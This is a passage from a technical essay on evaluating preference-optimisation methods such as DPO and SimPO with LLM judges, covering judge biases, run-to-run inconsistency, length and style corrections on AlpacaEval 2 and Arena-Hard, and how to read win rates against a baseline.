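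Researchers sometimes blame the judge when they cannot reproduce a published score. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports Arena-Hard win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct of 33.9% with DPO and 27.7% with SimPO. Meng and colleagues had published 35.2% for DPO and 36.5% for SimPO, so the ranking of the two methods is reversed. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the version of GPT used as the judge. That can hardly be the full explanation, because on Gemma-2-9B their SimPO score matches the published 57.8% and their DPO score is half a point below the published one. Differences in training or in the generated answers may have contributed.

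### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may favour answers from models of its own family, a bias known as self-preference. Li and colleagues measured it by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's ranking with the human one. On average, GPT-4 Turbo ranked five OpenAI models 0.6 places higher than humans did and four Claude models one place lower (the paper reports 0.8, but the four shifts are 0, 1, 2 and 1). With the ensemble of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the OpenAI models averaged 0.4 places too low and the Claude models half a place too high. The average bias became smaller, but Claude 2.1 rose three places.

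Changes in win rate can overstate self-preference. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in LMSYS's test, three Claude models gained between 11.4 and 16.8 points. Two non-Claude models, Yi-34B-Chat and Starling-LM-7B-beta, gained more than 20, so Claude 3 Opus being a more lenient judge could account for much of the Claude models' rise. Claude 3 Opus still ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, with win rates of 76.3% and 71.8%.

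Two DPO variants trained from the same SFT model belong to the same family, so neither has an obvious advantage of this kind. The bias can still enter through the training data. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and a method that follows those ratings more closely may do especially well with a GPT-4 judge. An easy way to check for this is to score the checkpoints again with a judge from another company. If the ranking reverses, the first result was partly due to the choice of judge.

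### The order of the answers

Feng and colleagues showed three small judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts disagreed. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B. These figures are upper limits on position bias, because a judge can also change its verdict at random.

Judging in both orders cancels a constant bias. Let $d$ be the true difference in favour of the tested model and $b$ the advantage of being shown first. The two verdicts are then $d+b$ and $d-b$, which average to $d$. The cancellation is imperfect when the judge has only five possible verdicts, because an answer already rated much better cannot gain from going first but can still lose from going second. Arena-Hard adds a further distortion by counting a strong win as three wins. Two slight wins give a win rate of 100% on a prompt, but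 if bias turns them into a strong win and a tie, the result is 3.5 wins out of 4, or 87.5%.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders still helps considerably. In Li and colleagues' one-order test, where the baseline's answer always came first, Arena-Hard's separability was 80.5% and its agreement 84.2%. The full procedure, which uses both orders, reached 87.4% and 90.9%. Part of the gain comes from having twice as many judgments.

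### Testing judges for consistency

Feng and colleagues built SAGE to test judges without human labels. It has 650 questions from real users and an existing benchmark, with six answers to each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, for a total of 19,500 judgments, which costs less than $7 with a cheap model. In the easy version, six models of very different strength wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality.

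The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order.

| Judge | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People, on a sample of 50 questions | 14.5% | 33.2% |

All thirteen judges did much worse on the hard version, which is the better guide to comparisons between checkpoints from one SFT model. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so the human figures show how often two people disagree, while the model figures show how often a model disagrees with itself.

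SAGE also checks whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with a single ranking. They are not if, for example, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The score is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 4.1 on the hard version, mostly because its verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Swapping the order produces conflicting verdicts on 25.0% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs, and each needs at least one change, so circular preferences add only about 0.3.

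Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. They had the judge write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair, which cut order conflicts by 16.1%. A panel of three strong judges had an inconsistency rate of 24.5% on the hard version, compared with 25.0% for its best member alone. Debates between several copies of one model mostly increased inconsistency. The rate for Qwen3-4B rose from 38.6% to 65.1%, although a larger Qwen3 model improved on the hard version.

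Training a model to judge usually helped, but using a better general model can help more. Skywork-Critic, a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, had a rate of 44.0%, compared with 57.3% for Llama-3.1-8B itself, but this was still far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.0%.

On questions with known correct preferences, judges with fewer order conflicts also tended to make fewer errors. The correlation between the thirteen judges' rankings on the two measures was 0.89. But consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be almost perfectly consistent and often wrong.

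### Repeating an unchanged run

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers. Yorke measured this in October 2026 with the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using a fixed set of answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the tested model, and o3-mini, the baseline. The judge was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, the setting that should minimise randomness in a model's output.

Three runs with the standard instructions gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on the equally spaced scale. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (a win for the tested model, a tie or a win for the baseline) between any two runs. The scores stayed close because these changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome differed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards the tested model and 49 towards the baseline.

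Most changes happened in close comparisons. On a rerun, the outcome changed for 43.4% of prompts that were exact ties in another run, and for about 5% of prompts with a strong margin in that run. Only 2.0% of all prompts switched directly from one winner to the other.

The 21.2% is probably high for a judge, since Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores. Yorke cites Ayyagari's tests of four other judges, in which 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed. LMSYS also found stable scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is clearly weaker than the baseline and got 23.1%, 22.9% and 22.8% in three runs. Two DPO checkpoints may both lose clearly to the baseline on most prompts and so have fairly stable scores. But the prompts that decide which checkpoint is better are likely to be the close ones, where the judge is least consistent.

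Small score changes can shift a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke ran the same setup three times, and GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models under Arena-Hard's own scoring method. The judge's randomness alone could produce a lead of about one point over a rival method.

Running the judge several times and averaging the scores reduces random variation. Yorke's three scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the runs are independent, averaging four would halve this to about 0.3, at four times the cost. Averaging would not remove a consistent bias in the judge.

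### Changing the instructions

Yorke also varied the instructions to see whether sensible alternatives would change the result. One alternative put factual and technical accuracy first and did not ask the judge to write its own answer. Another asked for the verdict without reasoning. A third told the judge that the task was coding assistance, which was true of only about half the prompts. Combining these choices in every way gave eight set-ups. Yorke ran the standard one three times and each of the others twice, which made 17 runs and 17,000 calls.

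| Instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the standard set-up | Outcomes that differ on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 21.2% |
| Standard, with coding description | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% |

Some outcomes would have changed without new instructions, so Yorke subtracts the average rerun rate of the two set-ups. For the accuracy-first instructions, 26.9 minus the average of 21.2 and 19.3 leaves 6.7 percentage points. For the verdict-only instructions, 28.2 points remain. The coding description adds 3.8 points, and most of its effect is on the mathematics prompts, where the description is false.

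The verdict-only judge was the most repeatable under both sets of criteria, but it called ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% under the standard instructions. A judge that often calls ties can be repeatable without distinguishing between responses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the shorter instructions also drop the steps of writing an answer and correcting errors.

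Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete data (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs. Replacing the judge also changed many outcomes. In an earlier experiment in May 2026, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.2 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0 points and changed the outcome on 35.0%. Two judges can therefore produce nearly the same win rate with different outcomes on many prompts.

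Yorke's data rarely show which verdict was right, because most of the prompts have no answer that a program can check. One exception was a programming problem with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them, but the standard judge rated the failing program decisively better. The judge preferred the passing program under the accuracy-first instructions, and also in a later rerun of the standard set-up. This single case can't establish which instructions are better, but it suggests running code where possible, whatever the judge's verdict.

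### The case for an open-weight judge

Most published win rates depend on a judge that only its provider can run. The provider may update the model without notice or retire it, as happened to gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 Turbo version that Arena-Hard v0.1 originally used as its judge. After that, nobody can score a new method under the old conditions. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

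Lushtaku and colleagues released JudgeArena in August 2026 to make such judges practical. The library runs AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard (both versions and its translations) with any judge the user selects. It saves the judge's instructions, the settings, the software versions and every judgment, so other researchers can repeat or re-analyse a run.

By default, its judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and JudgeArena converts the two scores into a probability:

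$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_B - s_A)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 57%, and a lead of nine gives 94%. Like AlpacaEval 2's token probabilities, this method preserves the strength of a preference, but it also works with judges whose token probabilities are hidden. Its scores are not comparable with the original benchmarks' published leaderboards because the procedures differ.

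Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges by measuring how well each matched 2,000 Chatbot Arena votes among twenty strong models. Cohen's kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (open weights) | 0.17 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | $0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash with Arena-Hard's instructions | 0.16 | $1.14 |
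| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 0.15 | $4.16 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 | $0.36 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (open weights, trained for judging) | 0.08 | $0.74 |

All the values are low. Single votes between strong models are hard to predict, and the researchers themselves reached only 0.20 when they re-judged 200 prompts in English and French. Lushtaku and colleagues write that their judges did better than this, but none of the values in the table does. The comparison between judges is more informative. In 2024 the open-weight Llama-3-70B was far behind GPT-4 Turbo on Arena-Hard, while Gemma-4-31B now matches a closed model at about half the price. At that rate, the 1,000 judgments for one checkpoint would cost about 25 cents, compared with LMSYS's estimate of $25 for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. (Arena-Hard's long answers could raise the figure somewhat.)

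Running the judge locally may also reduce random variation. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, whom Yorke cites, found no variation between repeated runs of locally hosted open-weight judges at temperature zero. However, Lushtaku and colleagues warn that calculations on GPUs can still differ slightly from run to run.

Open weights make self-preference easier to investigate but do not remove it, so a researcher who trains Gemma models with DPO variants should still add a judge from another family. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that an author who is free to choose the judge could also try many judges and settings and report the combination that most favours the new method. Fixing the judge and its instructions before seeing any scores prevents this, and JudgeArena's saved records let readers check which settings produced a reported result.

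## Correcting for length and formatting

Preference optimisation often makes a model's answers longer, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. A new method can therefore raise a model's win rate without improving the content of its answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard each offer a statistical correction for this, which sometimes changes which of two methods ranks higher.

### Why answers grow during preference training

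Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two sets of human preferences. In both sets, the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The trained models still wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Answers were longest with a small $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the SFT model.

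The DPO loss contributes to this. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer has more terms to adjust and a larger effect on the weights. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a version of the loss that is less sensitive to length produced answers 10–40% shorter and also performed better.

Park and colleagues proposed R-DPO, which adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside the brackets of the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this term equals 1 when the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. At the start of training, that cuts the pair's weight in the update from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, so the model learns most from pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter. R-DPO's win rates were close to 20% higher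 on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than those of plain DPO runs whose answers had the same average length.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, estimated how much of DPO's gain comes from length. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five baseline answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, and compared each tested answer with the baseline in the same range. The table shows win rates for the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO.

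| Model size | Average length (words) | Win rate, usual baseline | Win rate, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

Between 68% and 84% of DPO's gain in percentage points remains at matched length. Percentage points can mislead when win rates are this low, and length seems to matter more when the gain is measured in odds. DPO multiplied the 7B model's odds of winning by 2.4 against the usual baseline, but by only 1.6 at matched length. Even so, DPO improved all three models by more than length alone explains.

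### AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate

Writing new baseline answers for every length is laborious, so AlpacaEval 2 estimates the effect of length from the judge's existing verdicts. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to baseline $b$'s on prompt $x$:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt difficulty}}\Big).$$

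The model term is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage. The length term divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences. It then uses tanh to flatten large values towards 1 or −1, since going from long to very long should matter less than going from short to long. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ lets the effect of that difficulty differ between models.

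Dubois and colleagues first estimate $\gamma_x$ for all 805 prompts from the whole leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves earlier scores unchanged. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the predictions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

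Like the raw win rate, this score is symmetric between the two models, but it is an average of the regression's predictions, so the judge's verdicts affect it only through the fitted coefficients.

In an invented example, two checkpoints answer the same two prompts. Checkpoint A has a model term of −1.0 and a length coefficient of 0.8. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on the first prompt and half a standard deviation longer on the second, so its length terms are $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$ and $0.8 \times \tanh(0.5) = 0.37$. Checkpoint B has a better model term, −0.8, and its answers are the same length as the baseline's. For both checkpoints, the difficulty term is +0.4 on the first prompt and −0.4 on the second.

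| | Sum with length | Prediction | Sum without length | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, prompt 1 | 0.01 | 50.2% | −0.60 | 35.4% |
| A, prompt 2 | −1.03 | 26.3% | −1.40 | 19.8% |
| **A, average** | | **38.3%** | | **27.6%** |
| B, prompt 1 | −0.40 | 40.1% | −0.40 | 40.1% |
| B, prompt 2 | −1.20 | 23.1% | −1.20 | 23.1% |
| **B, average** | | **31.6%** | | **31.6%** |

A leads by 6.7 points before the correction and trails by 4.0 points after it.

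### Verbose prompts, human rankings and truncated answers

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to answer either as concisely as possible or "with as much detail as possible". A good correction should keep a model's score fairly stable across these instructions.

| Model | Raw win rate: verbose / standard / concise | Length-controlled: verbose / standard / concise |
|---|---|---|
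| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3 / 50.0 / 22.9 | 51.6 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 / 18.3 / 13.7 | 23.2 / 23.7 / 23.0 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 23.2 / 15.8 / 9.4 | 33.8 / 30.2 / 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 18.2 |

Across all six models, the spread relative to the average score fell from 25% to 10%. The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral but poorly for GPT-4-0613, whose scores span 13.8 points before correction and 12.2 after. Concise answers may lose some useful content, so part of the remaining difference may be real.

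The correction also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07 for this improvement, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The models that lost most on the leaderboard were open ones trained on preferences. One DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters against the baseline's 2,049, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. GPT-4-0613, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained twenty places.

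A correction can create new ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only strong answers of about the baseline's length. Short answers then always did badly, so the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. This raised the score from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, now part of the method, reduces it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

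### Arena-Hard's style control

Arena-Hard corrects for formatting as well as length. Its style control comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced the technique for human votes on Chatbot Arena. It adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\Big(s_i - s_j + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_{k,i}-f_{k,j}}{f_{k,i}+f_{k,j}}\Big).$$

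Here $f_{k,i}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in model $i$'s answer, and $c_k$ is the estimated effect of that feature. In Arena-Hard the four features are the answer's length in tokens and the density of headers, bold text and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The fit estimates model strengths and style effects together, and the corrected win rate uses only the model strengths.

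Unlike AlpacaEval 2's regression, this one gives all models the same style coefficients. A model's corrected score can therefore change when other models are added to or removed from the fit, but an unusual model has less influence over its own correction.

In the regression on human votes, length had by far the largest coefficient (0.249), followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If one unit of the normalised length feature is one standard deviation, an answer longer by that amount would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model. When length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Much of the apparent advantage of lists therefore seems to come from their appearing in longer answers. Correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place on Chatbot Arena and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

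To test style control on Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct four different style instructions and compared the results with its ordinary answers.

| Instruction | Average tokens | Uncorrected score | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown formatting as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
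| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detailed answers raised the uncorrected score by 9 points, more than many papers report for a new training method. With style control, the detailed answers scored 1.9 points lower than the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues found the same reversal with Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and concluded that nobody can game the corrected score by changing length or markdown. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four simple instructions, none of which was designed to exploit the correction.

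The markdown result suggests that style control can also overcorrect. Extra formatting raised Llama's uncorrected score by only 0.4 points, yet after correction the heavily formatted answers scored 6.8 points below the ordinary ones. The regression subtracts the typical benefit of formatting across models, even when a model gained almost nothing from it. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the content worse while the formatting hid this from the judge. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

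Li and colleagues found that style control also raised Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation with the style-controlled Chatbot Arena ranking on hard English prompts, from 94.9% to 98.6%. Separability barely changed, from 87.4% to 86.8%. Since both rankings had the same correction, the result shows that the judge and the human voters agree well once the estimated effect of style is removed, but not whether the correction removed the right amount.

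### When length carries content

A longer answer may contain an extra step, a warning or a worked example that the user needs. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. A regression on length cannot distinguish useful detail from padding, so it may remove the score gain from both.

Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that judges reward information more than length itself. When they repeated a GPT-4 answer three times, the result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But when they prompted GPT-4 Turbo for comprehensive, detailed answers, those answers won 65.8% of comparisons with its ordinary ones.

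They also had people judge GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three instructions. The "quality" instruction in the table asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical.

| Instruction | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

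Hu and colleagues point out that the raw win rates are much closer to the human verdicts than the length-controlled ones, and consider the correction unreliable. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the people in the first column saw answers of different lengths and the correction estimates what would happen at equal length. The last column is a better test. Against it, the length-controlled win rate is only 1.9 points off for the detailed answers, but 5.6 points too high for the concise ones and 9.5 points too low for the quality instruction. People still saw a clear improvement at matched length in the third case, and the regression attributed all of it to length. (GPT-4 Turbo wrote the matched baseline answers to a set length, which may have made them worse than its natural ones.)

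This problem is especially awkward for preference optimisation because training itself can change the length of a model's answers. If a DPO variant teaches a model to explain its code, the added explanation is part of the improvement. The length-controlled win rate describes a hypothetical version of the model whose answers match the baseline's length. It therefore credits a model with short answers for longer ones that it never wrote and that might not have been as good.

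### What the regressions assume and leave out

AlpacaEval 2 uses a single length coefficient for all of a model's answers, so the coefficient reflects an average over the benchmark's mix of prompts. Extra length may help in a travel plan but irritate someone who asked only for the date of an event.

The regression also needs a model's length differences to vary. If a checkpoint's answers are longer than the baseline's by nearly the same amount on every prompt, the length term is almost constant, and the regression can't separate it from the model term. The penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ then pushes most of the advantage into the model term, where it stays in the corrected score. Even if the differences vary more, a checkpoint that almost always writes more than the baseline has few answers as long as the baseline's, so the corrected score relies on extrapolation.

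Response length can still affect win rates after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO to obey length limits, had length-controlled win rates between 23% and 29%, depending on the length its instructions asked for. This six-point range is larger than many published differences between methods.

These corrections remove only the effects of features included in the regression. AlpacaEval 2's correction leaves out formatting, and Arena-Hard's leaves out tone. *Sentiment Control*, an analysis by the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, added emojis and emotional tone to the style features used to adjust rankings from human votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for the added features lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised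 that of Claude 3.7. Preference training could easily make a model more cheerful, and neither benchmark's standard correction would remove the resulting advantage. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) also reports that a constant output, unrelated to any prompt, obtained high win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, even with length control.

### When raw and corrected win rates disagree

Papers that report both win rates on AlpacaEval 2 show how much the choice between them can affect a comparison. The table takes one comparison each from Meng and colleagues, from *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* and from *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025). Lengths are average characters per answer.

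| Starting model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | CPO | 28.8% | 23.8% | 3,245 |
| | DPO | 24.9% | 26.8% | 1,808 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | DPO | 70.4% | 66.9% | 1,900 |
| | SimPO | 66.1% | 73.1% | 1,754 |
| | AlphaDPO | 65.3% | 74.9% | 1,682 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | SimPO | 16.5% | 17.7% | 1,803 |
| | LMPO | 14.9% | 20.9% | 1,351 |

In all three comparisons, the correction reverses the ranking in favour of the method with shorter answers. In the first, CPO, a variant without a reference model, produced answers 79% longer than DPO's, and the correction turned its raw lead of 3.9 points into a deficit of 3.0. CPO also beat DPO on Arena-Hard v0.1 without style control, by 22.6% to 16.3%. Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour long answers because its score has no length penalty.

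The Gemma results are harder to explain. DPO's answers are only 8% longer than SimPO's, yet the correction turns its 4.3-point lead into a 6.2-point deficit. DPO's score also falls, although its answers are shorter on average than the 2,049 characters that Dubois and colleagues list for the baseline. In the paper that reports the Gemma results, DPO on Llama-3-8B has almost the same average length, 1,909 characters, but its score rises from 39.5% to 41.8%. Average length therefore doesn't predict the size or direction of the correction. Each checkpoint has its own length coefficient, and the average doesn't show on which prompts it wrote much more or much less than the baseline. Checking such a reversal would require the individual answers and verdicts, or a comparison at matched length as in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

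A method can also lead on both measures by very different margins. DPOP, the new method in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a penalty on the reference model's most likely answer. On Llama-3-8B, it beats SimPO by 9.9 points on the raw win rate but by only 2.3 on the length-controlled one, with answers 17% longer. Someone deciding which model to deploy may care about the larger figure, since users will receive the answers at their actual length. The smaller figure is more relevant to whether the new loss improves content, and a lead of that size could easily be noise.

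## Choosing the baseline and reading a win rate

A win rate compares a model with one particular opponent, whether or not it is corrected for length. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO and reported a win rate of 33.8% on Arena-Hard v0.1, where the baseline is GPT-4-0314. This doesn't mean that their model is a third as good as GPT-4-0314 or that a third of its answers were correct, because the judge only picks the better of two answers. A wrong answer can beat a worse one, and a correct answer can lose to one that explains more.

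A win rate also depends on the judge. On the Arena-Hard leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 has a win rate of 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another (Kargi and Salinas, 2026, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*).

### The same gap at different levels

A lead of five percentage points means much more near 5% than near 50%. The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry prediction for a direct comparison, which divides one model's odds against the baseline by the other's. With log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the division becomes a subtraction. If models $i$ and $j$ have win rates $p_i$ and $p_j$ against the baseline, then

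$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(p_i) - \operatorname{logit}(p_j)\big).$$

A small gap $\Delta$ between two win rates near $p$ corresponds to a log-odds difference of about $\Delta/(p(1-p))$. A one-point gap near 5% is therefore about five times as large in log-odds as a one-point gap near 50%.

| Win rates against the baseline | Difference in log-odds | Implied win rate of the better model in a direct comparison |
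|---|---|---|
| 2% and 7% | 1.31 | 79% |
| 5% and 10% | 0.75 | 68% |
| 20% and 25% | 0.29 | 57% |
| 50% and 55% | 0.20 | 55% |
| 90% and 95% | 0.75 | 68% |

Meng and colleagues compared DPO and SimPO on Arena-Hard v0.1 from two starting models. From the Mistral-7B base model, DPO reached a win rate of 10.4% and SimPO 16.6%. These correspond to log-odds of −2.15 and −1.61, so SimPO should win about 63% of direct comparisons with DPO. From Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO reached 32.6% and SimPO 33.8%, or log-odds of −0.73 and −0.67, so SimPO should win only about 51%. SimPO's lead with Mistral is five times its lead with Llama in percentage points, but ten times in log-odds.

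Changing the baseline changes the percentage-point gap between the same models. Suppose a stronger baseline wins 80% of its comparisons with GPT-4-0314. Under the Bradley-Terry model, switching to the stronger baseline divides every model's odds of winning by four. The Mistral checkpoints would then score 2.8% and 4.7%, and the Llama checkpoints 10.8% and 11.3%. SimPO's leads would shrink from 6.2 and 1.2 points to 1.9 and 0.5, although its implied direct win rates would still be 63% and 51%. Percentage-point leads from papers that use different baselines are therefore not comparable.

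### Floors and ceilings

Small errors in a win rate become large errors in log-odds when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. Meng and colleagues' Mistral SFT model scored 1.3% on Arena-Hard, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 1.8%. That interval is less than a point wide, but the odds at its upper end are twice those at its lower end. The interval for SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 32.0% to 35.9%, is four times as wide in points, but the odds at its ends differ by a factor of only 1.2. DPO's score of 10.4% implies that it would beat the Mistral SFT model in about 90% of direct comparisons. This prediction is 93% if the SFT score is at the bottom of its interval and 86% if it is at the top.

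A score this low depends on very few verdicts. If all the SFT model's losses were strong, 13 strong wins or 38 slight wins among the 1,000 verdicts would produce 1.3%.

A win rate near zero can also hide real progress. If a checkpoint wins slightly in 5% of its verdicts and loses badly in the other 95%, its win rate under Arena-Hard's weights is 0.05 / (0.05 + 2.85), or 1.7%. If further training turns half of the bad losses into narrow ones, the win rate rises only to 2.6%. A scoring rule that ignored the strength of preferences would show no change. A model that already beats the baseline on nearly every prompt likewise has little room to show improvement.

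### Predicted and direct comparisons

The log-odds calculation assumes that a model's strength is the same on every prompt. In practice it varies, and a strong baseline reveals differences only on prompts where the tested models come close to it. Suppose the baseline always wins on 80% of prompts, and two checkpoints would be evenly matched there if the judge compared them directly. On the other 20%, the first checkpoint beats the baseline half the time and the second beats it 80% of the time. Their overall win rates are 10% and 16%, almost the same as those of the two Mistral checkpoints, so the formula again predicts that the second would win 63% of direct comparisons. But it would win only half of them on the first group of prompts and 80% on the other, or 56% overall.

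Arena-Hard counts a strong win three times, so the predicted 63% is a weighted win rate. The share of prompts on which SimPO gives the better answer could be higher or lower.

Direct comparisons can test such predictions. Meng and colleagues publish heatmaps of pairwise win rates among their Mistral checkpoints and the usual baseline, on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Anyone who wants to rely on the 63% should first check the measured value there.

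*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) reports direct comparisons of DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that normalises for length. At their best settings, the three methods had almost the same average score. SimPO won 51.1% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 47.5%, and it won 51.1% and lost 46.4% against LN-DPO. In a second set of comparisons, DPO won 44.3% against SimPO. The paper compares answers prompt by prompt because a few answers with extremely high scores can raise an average, which is a good reason. The results show that well-tuned variants can be very close in direct comparisons, but they do not test the predictions for Arena-Hard, because the scores appear to come from a reward model rather than a judge that reads both answers.

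### Which models make good baselines

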